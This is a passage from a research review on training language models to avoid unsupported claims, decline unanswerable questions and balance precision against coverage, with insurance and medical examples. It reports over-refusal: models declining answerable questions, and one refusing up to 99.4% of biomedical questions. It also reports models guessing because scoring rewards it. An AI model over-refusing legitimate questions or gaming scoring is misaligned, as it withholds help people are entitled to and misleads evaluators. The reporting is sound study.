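This partly answers the objection about HHEM, because it suggests the gain extends to real questions judged in another way. But the gain on those questions is much smaller than the 79 per cent fall in the HHEM rate. The comparison also covers the whole training process on a larger model, so it can't isolate the effect of the HHEM reward.

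Zhu and colleagues don't report the number of queries or what evidence the judges used. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, a difference of 2.9 points would require about 800 queries to reach two standard errors. Fewer might be enough, since both models answered the same queries. A judge without access to the policy could accept a plausible limit that the policy doesn't contain.

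INS-S1's best-known results come from Ant Group's own benchmark, INSEva. According to *INSEva* (2025), the questions draw on professional exams, regulatory standards and real business data. The current version has about 39,000 questions in nine areas, from actuarial reasoning to customer service. The larger INS-S1 scored 90.14, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.23 and DeepSeek-R1 at 82.47. Many questions have a fixed answer, and only the open-ended ones test whether an answer keeps to its source.

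INS-S1 also did well on a benchmark that Ant Group did not build. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed the test mainly at a Chinese university and describe it in *Design, Results and Industry Implications*. The smaller INS-S1 scored 88.5, compared with 81.2 for Qwen3 32B. This is good evidence of insurance knowledge, but the questions are mostly exam-style, so the test is a poor measure of unsupported claims in longer answers.

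### Training on clauses and on past claims

An earlier Chinese project, *InsQABench* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025), trained models on the insurance clauses themselves. The researchers selected paragraphs from insurance documents and had Google's Gemini write questions and answers about each one. In training, the model is given the right paragraph shuffled among others from the same document, and must identify the one that supports its answer. In about 5 per cent of the examples, Gemini marked the question as unanswerable.

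Two choices make this training easier than the real task. The researchers excluded distractors that were too similar to the right paragraph, although a model is most likely to confuse similar clauses. They also wrote each question from a single paragraph. In many policies, the cover for burst pipes is in one section and the exclusion for empty homes is in another. A model that has learned to look for one supporting paragraph may find the cover and miss the exclusion.

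Fine-tuning raised the scores. GLM4 9B's F1 score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 56.4 to 69.1. GPT-4o's rating of accuracy rose from 74.1 to 83.7 out of 100 when the fine-tuned model could also search the document repeatedly. But Ding and colleagues did not check whether the clauses supported each claim in the answers.

Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model on about two million past car warranty claims instead of policy wording. The model was trained to predict the recorded repair from the customer's complaint and the technician's diagnosis. For example, if the air conditioning doesn't work because the compressor has failed, the model might recommend replacing the compressor.

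People compared the model's recommendations with the recorded repairs in 200 test cases. They judged 81.5 per cent to be strong or perfect matches, against 62.1 per cent of the usable answers from a general model given only a prompt. On a subset with clear and consistent records, the trained model reached 92.0 per cent.

These are good results for a tool meant to help claims staff work faster, but they don't measure whether the warranty contract supports the recommendations. The contract isn't in the input, so the model can't check whether the compressor is covered. If staff have often approved a repair that the contract excludes, the model will learn to recommend it and the test will count the recommendation as correct. To measure support, Mo and colleagues would have to supply the contract and check each recommendation against its terms, much as InsClaimBench checks a decision rule by rule.

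## Training a model to say when it cannot answer

An insurance chatbot that keeps to the customer's policy will get questions that the policy doesn't answer. It then has to decline to answer at least part of the question, and what it should say depends on what information is missing.

| What is missing | Question | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the model | A patient asks whether apixaban is safe with an uncommon herbal remedy. The model has no documents. | "Some herbal remedies affect apixaban, but I don't know about this one. Please ask a pharmacist before you take it." |
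| A statement in the documents | A customer who was at home when a pipe burst asks whether the policy pays for the damage and for finding the leak. | "It covers the damage. It doesn't mention the cost of finding the leak, so please ask the claims team before you hire anyone." |
| A detail in the question | A doctor asks what dose of apixaban to prescribe. | "The usual adult dose is 5 mg twice a day, but some patients who are old, weigh little or have weak kidneys need half that. What are this patient's age, weight and kidney function?" |

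Each reply gives the supported part of the answer, then identifies the part that lacks support. Replying only "I can't help with that" would also avoid false claims, but the customer wouldn't learn that the policy covers the damage.

When a model declines to answer, it has to give the right reason, because the reader will use that reason to decide what to do next. A search may supply information the model lacks, but it can't find a clause that the policy doesn't contain. If a home insurer has issued several versions of a policy, the customer may have to say which one applies.

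In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether models correctly identify why they cannot answer a question. They took questions that models could answer from supplied passages and altered the question or the passages in one of six ways: removing a needed fact, making the wording ambiguous, introducing a contradiction, introducing a false assumption (such as by asking about a clause that doesn't exist), asking for more detail than the text gives, or asking for an opinion that facts can't settle.

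A model passed only if it declined for the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single passage, scoring 73.0 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, scoring 47.4 per cent. Reasoning models have no clear advantage. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and found that reasoning models struggle too.

### When a guess earns more than declining

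As Kalai and colleagues argue, a benchmark that gives no credit for declining to answer rewards any guess with a chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing can still earn credit whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The remedy is to make a wrong answer score less than no answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, did this in reinforcement learning with short factual questions. A correct answer earns +2, declining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. For a model with probability p of being right:

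- Expected reward for answering: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
- Reward for declining: 1

Answering pays when 3p − 1 > 1, so when p > 2/3. If a wrong answer costs e points instead of one, the condition becomes 2p − e(1 − p) > 1, which gives:

p > (1 + e) / (2 + e)

| Reward for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 (KnowRL) | 67% |
| −4 | 83% |
| −8 | 90% |

A question about a drug dose probably calls for one of the lower rows, and a question about opening hours for one of the upper ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold, t, and the scoring in the prompt. The model is to answer only if it is more than t confident. It gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 at 75 per cent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3)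 and 9 at 90 per cent. One model could then serve uses with different risks, provided it can judge how likely it is to be right.

KnowRL's full reward also has a term for correct formatting and one for the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. The 2/3 threshold therefore holds exactly only if these terms are the same whether the model answers or declines. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The figures are percentages of all questions:

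| Training | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 78.0 | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| KnowRL | 57.7 | 40.7 | 1.7 |
| KnowRL without the term for supported reasoning | 60.7 | 37.3 | 2.0 |
| KnowRL with −1 for declining | 78.7 | 20.3 | 1.0 |

The training turned about a quarter of the wrong answers into refusals and left the share of right answers unchanged. Most of this effect came from the scores for answering and declining, since dropping the term for supported reasoning made little difference.

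The last row matches the formula's prediction. If declining scores the same as a mistake, the break-even confidence is zero and the model should always guess. In that run, the model declined more often at first, then went back to guessing.

But the trained model still answered 59 per cent of the questions and got under 3 per cent of those right, although its reward favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 67 per cent. A reward can favour declining, but the model still has to learn to recognise the questions it will get wrong. Training can also make a model decline too often. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, some runs collapsed into refusals.

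### Making examples of when to decline

To teach a model the limits of its knowledge, developers first need to find them. They usually sample many replies to each training question and compare them with the known answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did. If 12 of 30 replies are right, the model has about a 40 per cent chance of answering that question correctly. Under KnowRL's scoring, that is below the break-even point for attempting an answer, so the training answer should be "I don't know".

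FAITH, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retested, samples several replies and uses their consistency to estimate whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether its answer reflects that knowledge. It then adds this estimate to the prompt as a label. As with ACPO, a consistent reply may still be wrong. The labels also go out of date when the developer switches to a model that knows more.

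To train a model to notice gaps in documents or questions, developers can take an answerable example and remove the evidence. If they delete the kidney function from a patient's notes, the right reply changes from giving a dose to asking about kidney function. Training on both versions teaches the model to check for that detail, because the two are otherwise identical.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build a test in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They had GPT-4.1-mini find and delete the details that determine the answer to a medical exam question. The same procedure could produce training data, but someone has to check that the answer is gone. If the limit on a policy also appears in the customer's schedule, deleting it from the main wording leaves the question answerable, and the example teaches the model to decline a question it could answer. Zhu and colleagues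 run a similar risk by making refusal examples from inconsistent FAQ pairs.

The mildest alterations in RefusalBench add a slight ambiguity or flaw that a competent reader can resolve, so the right response is still to answer. Including such cases in training should discourage a model from declining whenever something looks odd.

### Rewarding a model for naming the gap

A model trained only to say "I don't know" won't ask for missing information, such as a patient's kidney function. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore also rewards the model for explaining why it can't answer. On an unanswerable question, declining scores 0.3, and the model gets another 0.7 if a second model judges that it has correctly identified what is missing. Any other reply scores 0. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining −1.

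They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples from several fields, including medicine, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematical questions, about 30 per cent of them unanswerable. The table gives results on their own test, in per cent:

| Version | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named the gap | Answerable: declined | Answerable: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
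| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 82.4 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 67.5 |

Abstain-R1 correctly identified what was missing from unanswerable questions more often than DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, which did so for 50.1 per cent of them. Its training needed a penalty for declining answerable questions, because without one the model declined more than a third of them.

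Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the model in the last row, trained without any unanswerable questions, scored ten points higher on the answerable ones and almost never declined them. Learning to decline therefore lowered performance on answerable questions, at least in a model this small.

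The gain was also smaller on Abstain-QA, a test from other researchers that was not used in training. On this test, the model declined 40.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.0 per cent.

The reward is suited to teaching a model to decline when the documents or the question lack necessary information, but not when the model itself lacks the knowledge. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and declining scores −1, so a model that doesn't know the answer scores higher by guessing.

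### How often models decline questions they could answer

Over-refusal means declining a question that the model could have answered. It is rare in ordinary use. *HealMed* (2026) put open medical questions to four models in nine languages and counted replies that declined and gave no substantive information. GPT-4o did this 0.44 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 0.06 per cent.

Results differ when the prompt invites models to decline. In RefusalBench, which tells models they may decline, GPT-4o answered only 4.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions based on a single passage, but it also declined more than 60 per cent of the answerable ones. The wording of the prompt can't explain the whole gap between the two tests, because their questions are very different, but it probably explains some of it. Machcha and colleagues found that adding an "abstain" option to medical exam questions generally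 raised models' uncertainty much more than deleting the details needed to answer them.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) shows the downside of this in a clinical setting. The experiment added one example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models, which then declined a total of 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. Their earlier answers to those questions had an average F1 score of 0.70 against the reference answers, compared with 0.75 for their answers to the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The extra caution therefore removed good answers about as readily as bad ones.

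Models also decline too rarely. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions that the patient's record doesn't answer. They answered between 9 and 30 per cent of them when given the full record, and between 1 and 12 per cent when given only the most recent visit. A longer record probably offers more material for a plausible answer. Shortening the record isn't a safe fix, though, because the missing visits may hold the answers to other questions.

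Models sometimes refuse questions for reasons other than missing evidence. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused between 8.0 and 99.4 per cent of questions on five of eight benchmarks. On two of them, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the same model refused only 3 of 610 conversations about mental health, and Claude Opus 5 refused 10. A hospital that measures over-refusal should count these refusals separately, since teaching a model to judge evidence better is unlikely to change them.

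### Declining an answer or flagging a claim

For long answers, it matters a lot whether the model declines the whole answer or only the doubtful part. The answer in the earlier example has 12 claims, each 95 per cent likely to be right, so it has only a 54 per cent chance of containing no errors. If one error makes the whole answer wrong, a model using KnowRL's threshold of 67 per cent would decline it. If the model applied the same threshold to each claim separately, it would keep all 12.

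A model can leave out a doubtful claim, which is what UNIT-cut trains it to do, or state the claim and flag it. UNIT-ref, the variant by Wu and colleagues, does the second. It leaves the training answers as they are and adds a section at the end of each, based on the same estimates of the model's uncertainty:

- If no claim is uncertain, the section says that the model is confident in the answer.
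- If between one and ten claims are uncertain, it lists them.
- If more than ten are uncertain, it says that the model is unconfident about most of the answer.

The answers didn't become significantly more or less truthful or informative, as expected, since the training answers hadn't changed. The flags were poor at picking out false claims. In the main comparison by Wu and colleagues, the flags' balanced accuracy was between 50 and 55 per cent, while random flagging would score 50.

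A model can score 55 per cent and still miss most of the false claims in an answer. For example, if an answer has ten true claims and ten false ones, a model that flags three of the false claims and two of the true ones gets that score. The reader still gets seven false claims with no warning, and may trust them more because the model flagged other claims as doubtful.

The model had learned something about its own uncertainty. The flags scored between 57 and 72 per cent when Wu and colleagues compared them with the uncertainty estimates instead of the facts. But uncertainty is a weak guide to error. Even flags set directly from the estimates, with the best possible cut-off, would have scored only 57 to 66 per cent against the facts.

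A supplied document gives a better basis for flagging a claim, because a verifier can check whether any passage supports it. The developer must still decide whether to flag an unsupported claim or remove it. A possible drug interaction is often worth mentioning with a warning, since a patient who checks it with a pharmacist loses little if it is false. A £5,000 limit that appears nowhere in the policy is better left out, because a customer may remember the figure without the warning.

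## The tradeoff between precision and coverage

Training that makes a model say less can make it omit false claims or facts the customer needs. For example, the model might leave out a £5,000 limit that isn't in the policy, which is harmless, or a 30-day exclusion that is, which could mislead the customer about who will pay for the repairs. The usual scores often don't distinguish these omissions.

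### Four answers to one question

Suppose the customer who was away for six weeks asks the insurer's chatbot whether the policy covers the burst pipe and what to do next. In this hypothetical policy, a full answer needs eight facts:

1. The policy covers water damage from burst pipes.
2. It excludes this damage if the home has been empty for more than 30 days.
3. It covers damaged belongings as well as the building.
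4. It does not pay for the pipe itself.
5. The customer pays the first £250.
6. The customer must turn off the water to prevent more damage.
7. The customer must report the damage as soon as possible.
8. The insurer must approve any repairs that are not urgent.

The second fact reverses the answer, unless someone else was living in the house.

Answer A makes ten claims. Six are needed facts, including the exclusion, and one is filler about the claims line's opening hours. The policy doesn't support the other three, which are that it pays £5,000 towards finding the leak, sets a 14-day deadline for reporting it and pays for a hotel. Answer B is Answer A without those three claims. Answer C says only that the policy covers burst pipes and that the customer should report the damage soon. Answer D states every needed fact except the exclusion.

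| Answer | Claims | Supported | Needed facts stated | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.93 |

F1 here combines precision with true coverage, because the list of needed facts makes recall at K unnecessary.

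Removing false claims need not reduce coverage. B is more precise than A and gives the customer just as much useful information. Hegselmann and colleagues likewise reduced errors without losing key facts by cleaning the training summaries. Coverage falls when a method also removes supported claims, as in C.

D has the highest F1, but it would lead the customer to expect a payment that the policy rules out. A makes three false claims but at least mentions the exclusion. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it weights all eight facts equally, so leaving out the exclusion lowers the score no more than leaving out the £250.

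### Ranking models against a complete list of facts

Outside invented examples, researchers rarely have a complete list of the facts an answer should include. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) obtained one by studying race strategy in Formula 1. Timing data record every pit stop, so fixed rules can list what an explanation of a decision should mention. For a driver's tyre strategy, the list contains the number of stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyre changes and the finishing position.

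Six general models received the data for a sample of 207 decisions and explained the decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A language model extracted the claims from these explanations, and a program checked them against the data. The table shows the results in two of the languages.

| Model | Precision, English | Coverage, English | F1, English | Precision, Portuguese | Coverage, Portuguese | F1, Portuguese |
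|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The models rank differently by F1, which takes coverage into account, than by precision alone. In Portuguese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest precision but by far the highest F1. Santillana emphasises that Grok 4.3 ranks first by precision and last by F1 in Portuguese, but the margins are only 0.001 and 0.009, and Grok has the highest F1 in English. A more robust result is that the models differ little in precision but greatly in coverage. In English, precision ranges from 0.82 to 0.90 and coverage from 0.42 to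 0.84.

Asking for more detail did not reliably increase coverage. When five of the models were prompted to state every fact they could support, their average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Grok 4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27, a drop so odd that the measurement may be wrong. Santillana warns that failed claim extractions can count as zero coverage, and had to rescore some results for this reason.

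Santillana also fine-tuned several small models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on example explanations, and these models reached an F1 of about 0.98 in English. The two best general models scored 0.81 and 0.86, and the other four scored between 0.56 and 0.79. For Qwen2.5 3B, which has figures from before and after training, precision rose from 0.83 to nearly 1 and coverage from 0.67 to 0.97, while claims per answer fell from 7.0 to 5.6. So training can raise precision and coverage together if the examples state all the needed facts and nothing else.

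The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because a program wrote the training explanations from templates that always state the key facts, and the test rewards exactly those facts. Nobody has tested the small models on questions that don't fit the templates. The check also covers only a fixed set of fact types, so one general model got a perfect precision score even though it named a driver and a title fight that were not in its data.

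The warning about precision also applies to insurance and health, because an answer like C scores well on any measure based on precision alone. Santillana found a milder version of this effect in weather forecasts, where each record has fewer facts to omit. The success of the small models carries over only to narrow tasks. For example, an insurer could list the facts that a standard letter about a burst pipe must contain and train a small model to write it. Customers' own questions are too varied for a single list, and in medicine experts often disagree about which facts an answer must include.

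### Do more precise systems cover less?

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 AI systems on auditing 750 cases using hospital records. In one type of case, the system must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, reaches a verdict and writes a report that cites its evidence.

A language model then graded the reports on two measures. Claim precision, the share of a report's claims that the cited evidence supports, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Finding coverage, the share of required findings that a report addresses, ranged from 0.60 to 0.84. Each type of case had between four and eleven required findings.

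Across the 16 systems, the correlation between precision and coverage was −0.22, so the more precise systems tended to cover slightly less. This is weak evidence of a tradeoff, because with so few systems, researchers usually treat a correlation as different from zero only if it is stronger than about −0.5. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had by far the lowest coverage and below-average precision. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.54.

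Even a real correlation would be weak evidence about training, because claim precision depended mostly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and structures its work. All five OpenAI models ran in the same harness, and their claim precision was between 0.96 and 0.97, although they ranged from small to very capable. A system can also do fairly well on both measures. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest precision and slightly above average coverage.

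Among the unsupported claims, those that the evidence could not verify (uncertain claims) outnumbered those that it contradicted (refuted claims) by between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that systems with higher coverage tend to go beyond their evidence and seldom misread it. If so, the choice between precision and coverage is mostly about whether to keep uncertain claims. Removing these, unlike removing refuted claims, sometimes deprives the reader of true information.

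### Omissions in medical advice

The best evidence on the harm omissions can cause comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose 2026 revision tests recent models. The paper uses 100 cases based on questions that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, it lists many possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could follow from taking it wrongly or leaving it out.

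Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors by 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The systems' advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, so they were better at avoiding bad recommendations than at including all the good ones.

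The figure for omissions is probably somewhat too high. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of its task. A prompt asking for complete advice improved the general models' answers but made the clinical tools' answers worse.

The study shows the limits of training for precision alone, although it rates recommended actions, which differ somewhat from factual claims. Removing every wrong recommendation from these answers and changing nothing else would have left more than four fifths of the severe errors.

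### Setting the weights

The most direct way to set the balance is through the reward or score used in training. Suppose a needed fact earns m points and an unsupported claim costs c points. If a claim would supply a needed fact and has probability p of being supported, then:

- Expected gain from stating it: p × m − (1 − p) × c
- Stating it pays when p > c / (c + m)

| Value of a needed fact (m) | Cost of an unsupported claim (c) | Probability above which stating it pays |
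|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | Never |

The reward in the last row only penalises false statements, so a model can avoid any penalty by saying nothing, which encourages the over-refusal described earlier. Gringras (2026) makes this argument about safety training in *IatroBench*, and reports that Claude Opus gave a psychiatrist a schedule for reducing a sedative but refused it to a patient who was running out of pills. Baichuan-M3's gated penalty avoids the problem by staying close to zero until an answer is useful.

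Different claims need different pairs of weights. The £5,000 limit belongs in the second row, since a customer may spend money relying on it. The exclusion belongs in the third, because leaving it out is far worse than raising it unnecessarily. But when the probability that an exclusion applies is near 10 per cent, the model should tell the customer to check whether it applies, not state that it does.

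*First, do NOHARM* weights errors by consequence. Mild, moderate and severe errors count in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24, and this applies both to omissions and to wrong recommendations. Suppose the exclusion counts 24 in the burst pipe example and each of the other seven facts counts 1, for a total of 31. Then:

- Coverage of B: (24 + 5) / 31 = 0.94
- Coverage of D: 7 / 31 = 0.23

B now scores far higher than D, and it would outscore D whenever the exclusion counted for more than twice as much as each other fact. An insurer shouldn't simply copy the ratio, because Wu and colleagues chose it to keep the ranking of models stable, not to estimate how much worse a severe error is.

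A gentler weighting can fail. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

- Importance = α × relevance + β × centrality
- Weighted coverage = total importance of the facts stated ÷ total importance of all the facts

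α and β set how much each rating counts. Suppose both are 0.5, the exclusion gets the top rating on both scales, and the other seven facts get 4 out of 5 on both. The exclusion then counts 1 and the others 0.75 each, so D has a coverage of 0.84 and B has 0.76. The ratings measure importance to the topic, so several facts can get high ratings even if only one of them reverses the answer.

### Requiring a minimum coverage

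A developer can also set a minimum coverage and train for precision only among answers that reach it. The minimum should specify which facts an answer must include. A rule that an answer must state 80 per cent of the needed facts would reject B, which states 75 per cent, and accept D. A rule that every answer about burst pipes must mention the exclusion for empty homes would accept B and reject D, which omits it.

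For summaries, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, offer a minimum with a statistical guarantee. A model scores the importance of every sentence in a document, and the summary consists of the sentences above a cut-off, copied word for word. The researchers set the cut-off using 100 documents whose important sentences are already known, so that:

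Probability (the summary keeps at least a share β of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α

Here β is the minimum coverage and α is the tolerated failure rate. With β at 0.9 and α at 0.1, at least nine summaries in ten should keep 90 per cent or more of the important sentences.

Copying sentences from the source also prevents invention, but the summary may be long. In the doctor-patient conversations that Kuwahara and colleagues used as one of their tests, 81 per cent of the sentences counted as important, so there was little to cut. If a model then rewrites the copied sentences to read more smoothly, it could add invented details.

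### Deleting doubtful claims from a finished answer

The same statistical technique, conformal prediction, can protect precision instead. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to claims in 2024. The method leaves the model as it is and deletes doubtful claims from its answers:

1. The developer collects answers to n questions, and people label every claim in them true or false.
2. A scoring program, often another language model, gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1.
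3. For each answer, the developer notes the confidence of its highest-scoring false claim. A cut-off at that level would remove all the false claims in the answer.
4. The developer sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off for all answers.
5. In each new answer, the program deletes every claim at or below the cut-off.

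With 99 questions and α at 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th of the 99 numbers. At least 90 per cent of new answers should then contain no false claims, provided the new questions resemble the old ones.

Requiring 90 per cent of answers to contain no false claims is much stricter than requiring 90 per cent of claims to be true, because a single false claim makes the whole answer fail. The cut-off has to be higher than the score of every false claim in nine answers out of ten. If the scoring program gives an incorrect £5,000 limit a high score, a cut-off that removes it will also remove many true claims with lower scores.

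*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) illustrates the loss with a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering GPT-3.5's answer to meet the 90 per cent guarantee removed nearly all of it. The paper therefore lets the guarantee vary with the question, so that most answers keep at least 70 per cent of their claims. The guarantees then ranged from 50 to 85 per cent, and the shingles answer stayed almost whole with a guarantee of 63 per cent.

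In high-stakes uses, a developer may need the same guarantee for every answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the same answers to a set of medical questions, with fixed guarantees. The table gives the share of claims each method kept.

| Guarantee that an answer has no false claims | One cut-off for all answers | Cut-off varies with the question | Noh and colleagues' method |
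|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

The newest method averages three language models' confidence in each claim. It starts with the most certain claim and adds others in order until the product of their averages would fall below a cut-off. For example, claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 give products of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83, so a cut-off of 0.90 keeps the first three. The developer still uses labelled answers to set a separate cut-off for each group of questions.

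Keeping half of the claims is a large improvement on keeping 2 per cent, but losing the other half is still a heavy loss. The answers came mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model that makes fewer false claims should lose less. Better scoring also helps. Cherian and colleagues used it to raise the share of claims kept at a 90 per cent guarantee from 24 to 39 per cent.

The guarantee weakens when the questions change. Noh and colleagues set the cut-offs on easier questions and tested them on harder ones. The target was for 90 per cent of answers to be free of false claims, but only 82 to 88 per cent were, depending on the group. A correction raised this to between 89 and 94 per cent, but in two of the three groups the share of claims kept fell from 57 to 35 per cent and from 55 to 27 per cent. An insurer that changes its policy wording or launches a new product would need fresh labelled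 answers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found the same fragility outside medicine, including when irrelevant text distracted the system. They also point out that an empty answer counts as free of false claims, so a method can meet its target by deleting everything. They propose reporting how often an answer survives and whether what remains is enough to answer the question. The medical question set used above, introduced in *OLAPH* (2024), would allow a similar check because it divides the facts for each question into those an answer must have and those that are nice to have. The share of all claims kept doesn't show how many of the essential ones survived. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same choice between a stricter guarantee and a fuller answer in systems that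 search in several rounds.

Deletion can also make a good answer misleading. Suppose B's claim that the policy covers burst pipes scores 0.97 and the exclusion scores 0.85. A cut-off of 0.90 keeps the first and deletes the second. Every remaining claim is true, so the answer meets the guarantee, but the customer now expects a payment. Keeping a condition in the same claim as the statement it limits, as MedScore does, would prevent this. No deletion method can restore a fact that the model left out.

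### When to favour precision and when to favour coverage

Precision should usually come first when readers will act on a specific statement and can't easily check it. A customer wrongly told of a £5,000 limit may hire a leak detection firm, but if the answer leaves the limit out, the customer can still ask the claims team. Similarly, the next doctor may copy a wrong dose from a discharge summary, whereas a missing dose prompts a call to the ward. An insurer also has a legal reason to be careful with such statements, as the Air Canada case showed.

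Readers can't check a claim that the model leaves out, and an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one. Coverage should therefore take priority over precision for anything that could reverse a decision, such as an exclusion, an allergy or a dangerous drug interaction, and whenever a professional will check the output. A claims handler can dismiss an irrelevant exclusion in a minute, but may never think of one that the model didn't list.

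That last argument has a limit, because professionals don't use everything a model gives them. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 doctors, in which those who used GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those without AI but often left out good recommendations the model had made. A long list of possible exclusions may likewise help a claims handler less than a short one with the decisive exclusion at the top.

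Many documents need a different balance between precision and coverage in different parts. A discharge summary should list every drug the patient is taking, even those with incomplete records, but it should never include a guessed dose. If apixaban appears in the notes without a dose, the summary can list it as "apixaban, dose not recorded".

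## Whether the gains hold up in independent tests and against other methods

Most of the gains described so far come from tests run by each method's developers. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO, Meta's reinforcement learning method. They first rebuilt each method as closely as they could with its original models and tests. They then used each method separately to train the same starting model and gave all five resulting versions the same tests. None of the published results reproduced in full, and no method made the shared model substantially more factual.

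### Each method in its original setting

*FactAlign* (2024) learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence is good only if every claim in it is supported. The model then writes new answers for the next round of training, and there are three rounds in total.

This raised Gemma 2B's F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4 to 79.6 per cent. Mostly, the answers got longer, growing from 67 claims to 135. At the old precision, 135 claims would include about 105 supported ones, enough for full recall and an F1 of about 87. Length alone can therefore explain almost the whole gain. The paper's other two models started with longer answers, and their precision rose by 4 and 7 points.

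*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels each prompt with an estimate of what the model knows. On short factual questions whose answers it appeared to know, Llama 3 8B averaged 74.3 per cent accuracy across three datasets with FAITH, compared with 61.5 per cent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning with the labels accounted for 10.8 of the 12.8 points gained. Reinforcement learning added 1.5, and a last step, in which another model corrects the answer using Wikipedia, added 0.5.

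The table compares published changes with those that Amatya and colleagues measured, in percentage points unless marked.

| Method | What changed | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, compared with ordinary preference training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Answers preferred to those from ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | F1@100 of Gemma 2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
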